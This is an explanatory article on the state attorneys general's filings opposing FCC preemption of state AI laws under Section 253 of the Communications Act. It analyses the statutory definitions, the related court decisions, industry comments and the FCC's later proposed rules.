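# State attorneys general against FCC preemption of state AI laws

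## What the attorneys general filed, and the terms needed to follow it

On 17 December 2025, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to leave state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) alone. The FCC is the federal agency that regulates telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable communications. They made the request in *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025), a filing in an FCC inquiry into state and local barriers to building wired networks. The FCC had asked in one sentence of that inquiry whether state AI laws might be such a barrier.

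The attorneys general asked the FCC not to issue a declaratory ruling, which is an order that states what the law is, against state or local laws that govern or limit uses of AI. They also asked it to "stand down" so that Congress could decide first how much preemption there should be, if any. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law.

The signatories deferred to Congress on preemption, but that did not mean they wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. A month earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general in opposing a proposal to override those laws through the annual defense bill.

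Nine of the 23 jurisdictions are western states: Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Utah, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii. Six are in the Northeast: Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut and New Jersey. The rest are Minnesota, Wisconsin and Illinois in the Midwest, and Delaware, Maryland, the District of Columbia, North Carolina and Tennessee further south. *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, led the group. The signatories included 21 Democrats and only two Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah, and several accounts describe the group as bipartisan.

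Those accounts disagree about the date. The document is dated 17 December, the deadline for replies that the FCC set in *Build America* (2025), the notice that opened the inquiry. The National Law Review, in *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025), also gives 17 December. Bonta announced the filing a day later in a press release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), and Broadband Breakfast calls it a letter of 18 December. The law firm Duane Morris, in *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI*, gives 19 December. Broadband Breakfast published its report on 27 January 2026, nearly six weeks after the date on the document, so a reader who first sees the story there could mistake the filing for a newer event. The accounts also differ on the number of signatories. Bonta's office wrote that he had joined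 23 attorneys general, but the document has 23 signatories including him.

By the time of that report, the attorneys general of 19 states had submitted a second filing, *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai'i* (2026), on 15 January 2026. It responded to a companion FCC proposal about wireless networks. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, 18 attorneys general signed both filings. Michigan's signed only the January filing, and those of Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Utah signed only the December one. Without Utah's, Tennessee's attorney general was the only Republican to sign the January filing.

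Much of the January text repeats the December text word for word. The main addition concerns Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act, which limits how states and localities may regulate the placement of wireless facilities such as cell towers. The FCC had cited that provision alongside Section 253, which was at issue in December. The attorneys general answered that a provision about where to put equipment has nothing to do with AI.

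Both filings were replies to other people's comments. In December the attorneys general answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the telecommunications trade association INCOMPAS and a group called Connect AI, all of which supported preemption. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, reported that it also filed objections in both proceedings, the first jointly with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press.

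### The attorneys general and the FCC

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The job includes advising state agencies, representing the state in state and federal courts, and acting for the public in areas such as consumer protection and antitrust (National Association of Attorneys General, *What Attorneys General Do*). Attorneys general are elected by voters in most states and appointed in some. They can also sue the federal government when they believe it has broken the law (States United, *State Attorneys General & Your Wallet*).

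Their work as consumer protection enforcers gives them a direct stake in an inquiry about network construction. If the FCC declared state AI laws unenforceable, a company facing a state consumer protection case might answer that it had used AI and that the state therefore could not touch it. The attorneys general raise this possibility in the December filing and call it a significant intrusion into a traditional state function. They list the kinds of regulation they have in mind:

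- deepfakes and AI-generated explicit material
- disclosure when a consumer is dealing with certain kinds of AI
- the use of AI to set rents
- new forms of consumer scam
- the use of people's identities in AI-generated content
- consumers' right to opt out of important automated decisions

The footnotes to this list cite both codified statutes and numbered bills, so it is not a list only of laws in force. It includes a Tennessee statute on explicit material and a Utah statute on disclosure.

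The attorneys general would also be the ones to sue the FCC. Weiser had already threatened to sue over a December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws, a suit Broadband Breakfast counted as his 51st against the Trump administration.

The FCC has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute, chiefly in the Communications Act of 1934 and its amendments. It makes detailed rules to carry out the goals in those statutes. Whether the FCC may override a state law therefore depends mostly on what Congress wrote.

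### Express, field and conflict preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into express and implied forms.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, has a clause that overrides state laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. In such cases, the parties usually dispute how broadly the language applies.

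Implied preemption has two forms. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. The Supreme Court has reached that conclusion about nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. Conflict preemption is narrower and applies when nobody could comply with both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

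Section 253 is an express preemption provision, and the attorneys general treat it as the only statutory basis for the inquiry, so most of their argument concerns its wording. But an express clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court found that federal car safety regulation impliedly preempted state claims that the statute's preemption clause did not cover.

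Courts sometimes apply a presumption against preemption, under which they do not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it does. The states therefore cannot count on the presumption in a case under Section 253.

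### What each FCC document can do

The FCC issues several kinds of document, only some of which are legally binding. The table draws on definitions in the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) and on *The Rulemaking Process*, an outline by FCC lawyer Paula Silberthau. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which appears in the table, governs how federal agencies make rules and issue orders.

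| Document | Purpose | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of inquiry | The FCC gathers information or ideas on a broad subject | Changes no one's rights or duties; the APA does not require this step |
| Notice of proposed rulemaking | The FCC proposes new or changed rules and explains them | Changes nothing yet, but the APA generally requires notice of this kind before final rules |
| Comments | Anyone may support or oppose what the FCC has raised | Bind no one; they become part of the record |
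| Reply comments | Anyone may respond to the first round of comments | Same as comments |
| Report and order | The FCC adopts rules, changes them or declines to act | New rules bind once they take effect, typically 30 to 60 days after publication |
| Declaratory ruling | The FCC states what existing law means, to settle a dispute or remove uncertainty | Has the same force as the agency's other orders |

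The FCC usually proposes a rule, takes comments and then issues an order, sometimes after opening an inquiry. The December filing came at the inquiry stage, before the FCC had proposed any rule. The January filing responded to a formal proposal. The wireline inquiry has since reached the proposal stage too. In *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026), the FCC invited comments by 21 September and replies by 5 November 2026 on proposed rules for wired networks.

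A declaratory ruling can skip much of this process, which explains why the attorneys general objected so early and named that type of order. The FCC rule reproduced in the eCFR's *Declaratory rulings* allows the agency to issue one at a party's request or on its own initiative. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, classes such rulings in *Declaratory Orders* as a type of adjudication, closer to deciding a case than to writing a rule. The FCC had also written in its notice of inquiry that nothing in Section 253 stops it from declaring a whole category of state laws inconsistent with the statute. From the states' perspective, the FCC could move from an inquiry to a binding ruling without first proposing a rule.

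Comments bind nobody, but they matter in later litigation. Silberthau explains that a party asking the FCC to reconsider a final decision generally cannot rely on facts or arguments that no one presented earlier. She also lists the usual grounds for challenging FCC rules in court: the agency gave inadequate notice, exceeded the authority Congress gave it, or failed to reason properly from the record. The attorneys general raise all three in the December filing, parts of which read like a draft of the lawsuit that would follow. They raise the third in a footnote, arguing that the FCC had identified no actual effects of state AI laws.

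### Section 253 in plain words

Congress added Section 253 to the Communications Act in 1996, as part of a law meant to replace local telephone monopolies with competition. The section's heading in *Title 47—Telecommunications* of the U.S. Code is "Removal of barriers to entry". Four of its subsections are relevant to this dispute.

Subsection (a) bars any state or local legal requirement that prohibits any entity from providing telecommunications service, or has the effect of prohibiting it. Lawyers use the term "effective prohibition" for a rule that does not ban a service outright but has the same result. Telecommunications service means offering the public, for a fee, to carry users' information unchanged between points they choose. The Act separately defines an information service as offering a capability to generate, store, process or retrieve information by way of telecommunications,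 and subsection (a) does not mention information services.

Subsection (b) protects some state requirements from that prohibition. A state may impose requirements that are necessary to preserve universal service (the policy of making basic communications available to everyone), protect public safety and welfare, maintain the quality of telecommunications or safeguard consumers, as long as they do not favor one competitor over another. The attorneys general do not think this gives enough protection to consumer protection laws about AI, partly because each state would have to justify its own law and partly because they think their interests in AI go well beyond the listed purposes.

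Subsection (c) protects the power of states and localities to manage public rights-of-way, such as the streets companies lay cable under, and to charge fair and reasonable fees for using them. Most of the FCC's inquiry concerned right-of-way issues: slow permits, high fees, and demands that companies install extra conduit or repave whole streets in return for approval.

Under subsection (d), if the FCC determines, after notice and an opportunity for public comment, that a state or local requirement violates subsection (a) or (b), it must preempt enforcement of that requirement to the extent necessary to correct the violation. The FCC has used this power against exclusive franchises, obligations on new entrants to build out their networks, laws shielding rural telephone companies from competitors, and duplicate fees for rights-of-way. Each of those requirements applied to telecommunications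 companies as such, unlike a law about deepfakes or rent-setting software. An FCC ruling against such a law would take Section 253 well beyond these precedents.

### The four arguments

The attorneys general divide their case in the December filing into four parts:

1. AI, a term the FCC never defined, takes in a vast range of software and is an information service.
2. Section 253 protects only telecommunications service, so it gives the FCC no power to preempt state laws about information services.
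3. Preemption would damage legitimate state interests, even to the point of stopping a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of AI-invented citations.
4. The notice is too vague to support any action, because the FCC identified neither the state laws it might preempt nor any harm those laws had done to telecommunications.

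## What the FCC asked about AI laws, and what it did with the answers

The question about state AI laws came to the FCC from the White House. In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. One line directed the FCC to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with the agency's duties and powers under the Communications Act. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, called this role "outsized."

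The Action Plan's instruction concerned interference with the FCC's own work, while the test in Section 253 is whether state rules stop companies from providing telecommunications service. To act on the instruction by preempting state laws, the FCC needed a provision of the Communications Act that applies to laws about AI.

In September 2025, Chairman Brendan Carr suggested that Section 253 and Section 332, which covers mobile services, could support a broader federal role in AI policy, according to PYMNTS, a financial technology news site that cited Politico. On 30 September the FCC asked formal questions about the idea in two notices, the wireline inquiry and the companion wireless proposal.

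### One sentence in the wireline inquiry

The FCC asked about AI laws in a single sentence, in paragraph 53 of a 64-paragraph document. It noted in that paragraph that AI is beginning to play a bigger role in communications services, then asked if it should consider whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" prohibit or effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications service.

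The FCC asked only whether to look into the matter, and did not suggest that any AI law had in fact prohibited service. Its description covers any law governing any use of AI by anyone, including a law on deepfakes or hiring software, but the harm has to fall on wireline telecommunications service, as Section 253 requires. Supporters of preemption mostly wrote about AI inside telephone and broadband networks, whereas the attorneys general wrote about everything else the description covers, so the two sides often seem to be arguing about different proposals.

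The sentence appears in a list of examples the FCC gave when it invited comment on any other type of state requirement that might prohibit service. The example before it was state rules that make carriers keep offering older voice services. Unlike most state AI laws, such rules apply specifically to telephone companies.

For any requirement they named, commenters were to explain why it has a prohibitive effect and why the exceptions in Section 253(b) and (c) do not save it. In paragraph 54 the FCC went further, in case it decided to open a preemption case on its own initiative. It asked providers to:

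- identify the specific statute, regulation or legal requirement
- describe how it has actually or effectively prohibited them from providing wireline telecommunications service
- analyze why neither exception protects it
- supply any other facts or documents that the FCC would need to consider a petition for preemption

The second request is the hardest to satisfy for an AI law because it concerns something that has already happened to a provider. Neither a bill that might pass nor a guess about how a new law might affect a network would meet it. The FCC claims that it may rule on whole categories of state law, which would give it another route to preemption.

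Of the three commissioners, only Anna Gomez mentioned AI laws in a separate statement on the inquiry. She supported the work on permits but warned her colleagues against "getting sidetracked" by attempts to revive "a failed congressional effort". She was apparently referring to the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had removed from a budget bill that July. She wrote that states can be useful places to test what works, and she called the FCC's authority in this area "dubious at best".

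### Four paragraphs in the wireless proposal

The FCC gave AI more space in the wireless proposal, with its own heading and four paragraphs. In paragraph 75, the FCC wrote that mobile operators use AI to manage and optimize their networks and face an increasingly complex set of state and local AI regulations. It asked whether those regulations may effectively prohibit wireless companies from providing "covered service using AI technologies". "Covered service" here means the telecommunications and personal wireless services that Sections 253 and 332(c)(7) protect.

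The FCC added "using AI technologies" to its question, but the statute does not mention using AI. Section 253 protects a company's ability to provide a service, and a carrier that cannot use AI to screen calls can still connect them. The difference between providing a service and using AI to provide it would matter less if an effective prohibition included anything that stops a company from improving its service. In paragraph 73, the FCC had asked whether to write that definition into its rules, though it was discussing local limits on adding antennas.

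The FCC's evidence for a "complex landscape" of regulation is a footnote citing a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. According to that count, every state had introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 measures. The count does not show that any of these measures affected a wireless network.

The same footnote cites a letter from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. According to the FCC, CTIA had urged it to consider whether state and local laws on broadband could hold back the development of AI. The FCC asked the reverse question, whether laws on AI could hold back communications.

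In paragraph 76 the FCC quoted the Action Plan and made a connection the plan lacked, linking it to two of the FCC's responsibilities, which are bringing better service and new technologies to consumers and making efficient use of the radio spectrum. If AI helps an operator carry more traffic on the same frequencies, a state law that restricts such tools could arguably interfere with the FCC's work. But Section 253 would apply only if the law prohibited service or effectively prohibited it.

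The next two paragraphs contain the most open-ended requests. In paragraph 77, the FCC asked how state AI regulations are "impeding the advancement" of telecommunications and personal wireless service, which is an easier standard to meet than prohibiting service. It also asked commenters to "provide legal theories on how the Commission has authority" to preempt those regulations under Sections 253 and 332(c)(7). In paragraph 78, it requested specific examples and asked whether the regulations are too broad, hard to implement, or likely to prevent the deployment of AI infrastructure.

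The FCC added the request for legal theories and the reference to CTIA's letter after the draft, according to a comparison with the adopted text in the law firm TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Reforms to Streamline Tower and Wireless Infrastructure* (2025). The FCC asked how it has authority, rather than whether it does, and left the answer to the public. This suggests that it wanted to keep preemption as an option but had not settled on a legal basis for it. *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), from the law firm HWG, described the broad requests as a chance for its clients to shape the FCC's perspective on AI.

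### What supporters of preemption asked for

INCOMPAS, whose members include competitive network companies and technology firms, took up the invitation in the wireline docket. INCOMPAS (2025) filed 36 pages of comments on 18 November, about a third of them on AI. Its members, it wrote, are developing tools that will use AI to:

- detect robocalls, faked caller numbers and scam messages
- answer routine customer questions
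- route calls and give priority to emergencies
- convert text to speech for people with hearing or speech disabilities

It also named traffic engineering, predictive maintenance, demand management, and software that helps companies prepare permit applications and environmental reviews. In its view, a state law that blocks or materially constrains the use of AI for core network functions is an effective prohibition, because the law limits a provider's ability to compete, expand or improve its service.

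INCOMPAS warned that states might require some certificate of AI governance before granting a permit for fiber or a data center. They might also restrict the algorithms carriers use to run networks or catch fraud. It said differences among state laws might discourage investment too, because companies build networks where they expect demand, and they would be less sure where AI applications would be viable.

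The argument about investment goes much further than the others. A law about AI in hiring or medicine could reduce demand for AI products, which could reduce demand for data traffic, which could make a fiber route less profitable. By that reasoning, almost any law that burdens an AI business would be a barrier to telecommunications, and Section 253 would have no obvious limit.

INCOMPAS did name particular laws. It criticized California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, for basing its thresholds on revenue and computing power instead of on what a model can do. INCOMPAS expected this to burden leading American companies and leave many foreign competitors outside the law's reach. It also criticized New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of certain hiring software, because experts do not agree on how to conduct them. These complaints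 have little to do with providing telecommunications service.

INCOMPAS's example from California's Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act is more relevant. INCOMPAS wrote that the measure would require impact assessments for AI systems that pose a "significant risk" to consumers, and that it could cover call analytics, robocall blocking or network management. Such an assessment might delay a new tool or make it more expensive. But INCOMPAS said only that the measure might cover these uses, and having to assess a tool is a lesser burden than being unable to offer service.

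Much of the rest is conditional too. INCOMPAS's discussion of permits covered proposals that "if enacted" may inhibit construction, and obligations that states "might adopt". It named no state that had imposed an AI condition on a fiber permit or banned AI tools for preparing one. INCOMPAS reported that state legislators had introduced more than 1,080 AI bills in 2025, and that California had enacted about 25 laws directly regulating AI in 2024 and 2025. Like the FCC's own figures, these numbers measure legislative activity. Measured against paragraph 54, the comments identify some specific laws but do not show that any of them has prohibited a provider from offering service. INCOMPAS urged the FCC to ask for specific examples of AI-related permitting barriers to build a fuller record.

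INCOMPAS called its request "targeted" because it did not want the FCC to regulate AI models in general and would let states keep reasonable, competitively neutral control of their rights-of-way. The FCC would strike down only state measures that impede core network operations, and states could still regulate AI in other contexts. If Section 253 was not enough, INCOMPAS wrote, the FCC should recommend that Congress pass a law to supplement its authority.

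This request is much narrower than what the attorneys general feared, since it would leave laws on deepfakes and rent-setting software alone. But SB 53 fits it poorly, because that law regulates AI models and not their use in networks. It is also unclear which laws the request would cover. INCOMPAS lists automated customer service among the uses that state AI laws could threaten, and some states require businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. A phone company might argue that such a law burdens its operations, while a state would call it ordinary consumer protection.

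Other business groups made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote in its wireline comments that inconsistent state AI regulations raise compliance costs and delay construction. It warned that a patchwork of state laws "could limit" the use of AI for network management, troubleshooting, self-repairing networks and customer service.

Companies and trade associations in the wireless docket said that local AI rules could be adding to the delays they had long blamed on fees and tower restrictions, according to Telecompetitor's *Local AI regulation enters into debate over reducing barriers to wireless infrastructure*. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the Chamber in the same docket, argued that faster permits are necessary for Americans to lead on AI. That argument resembles CTIA's and is easier to defend, because AI services need networks. But while it supports faster permits,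 it gives the FCC no reason to override a state's AI law.

### The objections

Opponents of preemption included EPIC and its partners, and the attorneys general. The attorneys general objected partly to the breadth of the word "AI". In the December filing, the California Attorney General and the other signatories pointed out that machine learning is used to recommend films, rank products in online shops and help with medical diagnosis. These uses have little to do with running a telephone network, but the FCC had not excluded them from its question.

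TechFreedom raised a more limited objection in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025, outside both FCC dockets. It argued that courts will not uphold FCC preemption of state AI laws that do not directly affect communications networks. That argument would rule out preemption of most of the laws the attorneys general are worried about losing. It would not settle the case INCOMPAS cares about most, in which a state restricts the software a carrier uses to run its network. To decide that case, the FCC or a court would need an actual law and evidence of its effect on service.

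### What the FCC did next

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted proposed rules for wired networks, the wireline proposal. The FCC made four main proposals:

- If a state or local government does not act within 120 days on all the authorizations a project needs to use a right-of-way, the FCC would presume an effective prohibition. The government could try to rebut the presumption.
- Fees could cover only a reasonable approximation of the government's actual, direct costs, and the FCC would set "safe harbor" amounts that it presumes to be lawful.
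- Anything a government demands in kind, such as extra conduit, would count toward those amounts. In the FCC's example, a city with a limit of $3,000 that demands $1,200 worth of conduit could charge only $1,800 more, unless it could show higher costs.
- Governments could not impose extra requirements on telecommunications infrastructure because it may also carry other services, such as broadband.

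Neither these proposals nor the rest of the document concerns AI laws. The term "AI" appears only in the name of a commenter, Connect AI, and in Gomez's statement, where she calls wired networks necessary for American leadership in AI. Even the FCC's summary of its 2025 inquiry omits the AI question, though it mentions delays, fees, in-kind demands, networks that carry several services, and "other types of state and local requirements".

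The FCC did not explain the omission. The evidence on permits and fees was much stronger than the evidence on AI. Crown Castle, a fiber company, reported that permits from Los Angeles's transportation department took nine months on average. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 13 departments and 70 people review a single application. According to USTelecom, a trade association, a Minnesota city had asked for nearly $30,000 in fees for one block. The FCC could cite a place, a requirement and a burden in each case, but INCOMPAS had offered nothing comparable in the AI examples described above.

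Supporters of preemption did get some of what they wanted on construction. INCOMPAS had asked for cost-based fees, safe harbors and a deadline, though it wanted 30 days. It had also asked the FCC to confirm that Section 253 protects fiber that carries both AI applications and telecommunications. The FCC tentatively agreed with the general principle that infrastructure keeps its protection when it also carries other services, and cited INCOMPAS and Connect AI.

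These proposals would also deal with some of the AI problems that INCOMPAS had imagined. If a state made fiber permits depend on an AI certificate and the review took more than 120 days, the FCC would presume an effective prohibition whatever the reason for the delay, without having to decide anything about AI law. None of the four proposals would cover a law on how a carrier screens calls or uses chatbots.

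In paragraph 10, however, the FCC wrote that it is evaluating allegations about "certain specific state and local government requirements" to decide whether to open a preemption case on its own initiative. It did not identify those requirements. They could include AI laws, since INCOMPAS had named several, but the complaints about permits and fees are far more numerous and specific and fit the FCC's past use of Section 253 much better. The statement is therefore weak evidence that a case against a state AI law is coming.

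The comment and reply deadlines for the wireline proposal have passed, so the FCC can now adopt final rules on permits and fees. A binding rule on state AI laws would be harder to add, because the FCC raised that subject in this docket only at the inquiry stage.

The wireless docket is different because its AI questions are part of a notice of proposed rulemaking. The FCC published the notice in the Federal Register on 1 December 2025, with comments due on 31 December and replies on 15 January 2026, according to the American Planning Association's *FCC Updates Regulations on Wireless Telecommunication Infrastructure*. After that, the FCC could move to final rules on its wireless proposals. But even there it had proposed no rule on AI laws and had only asked for examples and legal theories, so states could object that they never had a specific AI rule to comment on. The federal AI disclosure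 standard that the President told the FCC to consider in December 2025 is a separate project.

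## Whether AI is a telecommunications service or an information service

Federal communications law distinguishes services that carry people's messages from services that process their information. The attorneys general base their main legal argument on that distinction. The argument is convincing for most AI products but weaker for the software that telephone companies use to run their own networks.

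The FCC drew the line before Congress did. In a 1980 decision known as Computer II, it separated "basic" services, which moved a customer's information from one place to another, from "enhanced" services, which used computers to act on that information. It regulated basic services much like a utility and left enhanced services largely alone. Congress adopted similar categories in 1996, and the definitions are now in 47 U.S.C. § 153:

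- Telecommunications, in paragraph (50), means sending information the user has chosen between points the user has specified, "without change in the form or content of the information".
- Telecommunications service, in paragraph (53), means offering telecommunications for a fee to the public, or to a group of users so broad that the public can effectively get it, "regardless of the facilities used".
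- Information service, in paragraph (24), means offering a capability to generate, acquire, store, transform, process, retrieve, use or make available information by way of telecommunications. Electronic publishing counts as one, and there is an exception for running telecommunications networks.

An ordinary phone call is telecommunications because the caller chooses whom to reach and what to say, and the words arrive as spoken. A search engine is an information service because the user sends a query and gets something different back. Both kinds of service are offered to customers, so software that a company uses only internally is not, by itself, either kind.

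### The states' argument, premise by premise

In the December filing, the States of Arizona, California, et al. argue in four steps:

1. AI is software that processes information.
2. Products built on AI are therefore information services.
3. The FCC has no authority to regulate information services.
4. Where the FCC cannot regulate, it cannot preempt state law.

AI is software that processes information. The attorneys general cite Weiser's description of AI as a type of software and testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI has existed for decades. If AI is just a newer form of data processing, it belongs with the computer services that the FCC chose not to regulate as utilities in 1980.

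The attorneys general's claim that AI products are information services is too broad. Their examples include self-driving vehicles and the practice of medicine, but a car that steers itself with an onboard computer does not offer information via telecommunications, and neither does a hospital that runs diagnostic software on its own machines. This mistake does not help the FCC, however, because something that is neither an information service nor a telecommunications service is still outside the protection of Section 253.

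The information service label could even hurt the states. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* that Minnesota could not apply its telephone regulations to Charter's internet-based phone service. The court classified the product as an information service and held that state regulation of such services conflicts with a federal policy of leaving them unregulated. Minnesota's attorney general signed the December filing, which does not address *Lange*. A company fighting a state AI law could quote the filing's description of AI and cite that decision.

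That argument would face obstacles. The Minnesota case concerned utility-style regulation of a phone service, which is very different from a deepfake law. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a federal policy can preempt state law without a supporting statute or regulation. Still, the states would be safer arguing only that AI products are not telecommunications services, which is all they need to show under Section 253(a).

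The claim that the FCC cannot regulate information services also needs a qualification, because the FCC has some power over matters outside its main responsibilities when it needs that power to carry out a duty Congress gave it. Lawyers call this ancillary authority, and the attorneys general allow for it in a footnote quoting a 1990 court decision about matters "incidental" to communication by wire. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that the FCC must tie any such action to a specific responsibility in the statute. It is hard to see which responsibility would require the FCC to regulate deepfakes or rent-setting software.

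### What Mozilla and In re MCP decided

The attorneys general rely on two court decisions about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Neither case was about AI.

The attorneys general cite *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) to argue that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it cannot regulate. In 2018 the FCC classified broadband internet access as an information service, repealed most of its net neutrality rules, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit upheld the classification but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. The court wrote that in any area where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

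The FCC had defended the ban on two grounds. One was the "impossibility exception", which lets it preempt state regulation of in-state communications when they are inseparable from interstate ones. The other was the federal policy of leaving information services unregulated. The court ruled that neither gave the FCC power that Congress had not granted. The impossibility exception applies only if the FCC already has authority over the service.

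Other courts have since reasoned similarly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net neutrality law, and in 2024 the Second Circuit ruled that federal law did not preempt a New York law requiring cheap broadband plans for low-income households. These decisions make it very difficult for the FCC to override state AI laws just because it would prefer that nobody regulate AI.

But the *Mozilla* court left open the possibility that a particular state law might conflict with a valid federal rule, since no particular state law was before it. The court also did not decide what happens when Congress has written a preemption provision itself, because the FCC had not based its ban on Section 253.

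The attorneys general rely on *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) to classify AI products as information services. In 2024 the FCC had reversed itself and classified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could restore net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit struck down that order in January 2025, holding that broadband providers offer an information service. The attorneys general quote a different part of the opinion, where the court wrote that "everyone agrees" that edge providers also offer information services. Edge providers are companies such as Netflix, Amazon and Google that people reach over the internet.

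The court did not have to decide that point because nobody in the case disputed it. The quotation shows that lawyers on both sides considered it obvious. The court's holding gives the states stronger support, because if a company that connects people to the internet offers an information service, a company that runs a chatbot on the internet surely does too.

The holding also weakens the case for preemption in a way the attorneys general do not mention. If broadband is an information service, a state AI law that makes only broadband harder to sell does not affect a telecommunications service. INCOMPAS's argument that AI laws could discourage investment in fiber depends heavily on demand for data traffic. To use Section 253, INCOMPAS would have to show that these laws affect telephone service or another telecommunications service that uses the same fiber.

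### The exception the attorneys general left out

The attorneys general quote the statutory definition of an information service only up to the words "via telecommunications". The rest of the sentence excludes any use of the capabilities the definition covers "for the management, control, or operation of a telecommunications system" or for "the management of a telecommunications service".

AI that routes telephone traffic fits those words well. A carrier might use a model to predict where its network will be congested and send calls by another path. The model processes information, but the carrier uses it to operate a telecommunications system. The caller still chooses the destination, and what the caller says still arrives unchanged. The call remains a telecommunications service "regardless of the facilities used", including those that run on AI.

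The exception does not make the routing model a telecommunications service, because customers pay for calls and the model is one of the tools the carrier uses to deliver them. But a state law restricting the model would regulate part of how a carrier provides telecommunications service, so the states could not defend the law by saying that AI is an information service.

The boundary of the exception is less clear for tools that also benefit customers. The parties in *Mozilla* argued about the system that translates website names into numerical addresses and about caching, which stores copies of popular content closer to users. Both help a network run smoothly, but the FCC maintained that the exception is about a carrier's internal operations and that these tools mainly serve users. The D.C. Circuit accepted that view as reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to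 agencies in this way, so a court would now have to interpret the exception for itself. Traffic routing would probably qualify under any reading because customers never deal with it directly.

The omission matters because INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce had raised this kind of AI. The attorneys general quote both in the December filing and reply that these groups confuse using software in their business with providing a telecommunications service. That is a fair answer for workforce management, which is also on INCOMPAS's list, but not for call routing, which is part of connecting a call. The attorneys general also describe AI technologies as "users of telecommunications", which fits a chatbot but not a routing model that helps run the network.

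### Does the FCC need to regulate AI to preempt an AI law?

The strongest reply to the states is to their claim that the FCC cannot preempt where it cannot regulate. Section 253 directs the FCC to preempt, whereas in *Mozilla* the FCC was trying to preempt without such a statute. Whether a requirement violates Section 253(a) depends on its effect on telecommunications service, so a requirement can violate it even if it governs something the FCC has no power to regulate.

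The FCC already uses Section 253 to block state and local restrictions that concern matters outside its authority. It does not regulate road repair, but in 2018 it ruled that a city or state may not impose a general freeze on permits for telecommunications construction, even if the stated purpose is to protect the streets.

The same reasoning could apply to AI in an extreme case. Suppose a state law required a human to approve every decision made by an automated system. The law would be about AI, and most of what it covered would be information services or ordinary business software. But if the state enforced it against telephone switching, no phone company could operate, so the law would plainly prohibit telecommunications service. The FCC could act against it on that basis without claiming any power to regulate AI. EPIC and its partners told the FCC that Congress had not given it jurisdiction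 to preempt state AI regulations, which is too broad as a rule for every possible law.

But this reply gives the FCC much less authority than its question about AI laws implied. Section 253(d) allows preemption only to the extent necessary, so the FCC could stop the state in the example from applying the law to telephone switches, but not to hiring software or medical devices. Separately from the question of how to classify AI, the states also argue that Congress would have had to speak much more clearly before the FCC could override whole categories of state law.

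### Four kinds of AI

The attorneys general discuss chatbots and ride-hailing apps, while the business groups mostly discuss customer service and network management. The table classifies one example of each.

| Kind of AI | Classification | Could Section 253 override a state law about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Information service | Only if the law also prevented someone from providing telecommunications service, which is very unlikely |
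| Ride-hailing app | Information service; the ride itself is neither kind of service | Same as for the chatbot |
| Phone company's customer-service bot | Unclear; probably an information service or no separate service at all | Only if the law seriously hindered the company's telecommunications service, which is unlikely |
| Automated traffic routing | Within the network-management exception, so not an information service | Possibly, if the law in effect prohibited telecommunications service |

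A chatbot generates new text in response to what the user types, so it cannot be telecommunications, even when people reach it by telephone. In December 2024 OpenAI set up a US phone number for talking to ChatGPT. The phone company that carries such a call provides a telecommunications service, and OpenAI provides an information service. If a state restricted what the chatbot could tell a child, the phone company could carry calls exactly as before.

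The ride-hailing app matches passengers with drivers and suggests prices, which the attorneys general say "quite obviously" makes it an information service. It uses telecommunications to send that information, as almost every modern business does.

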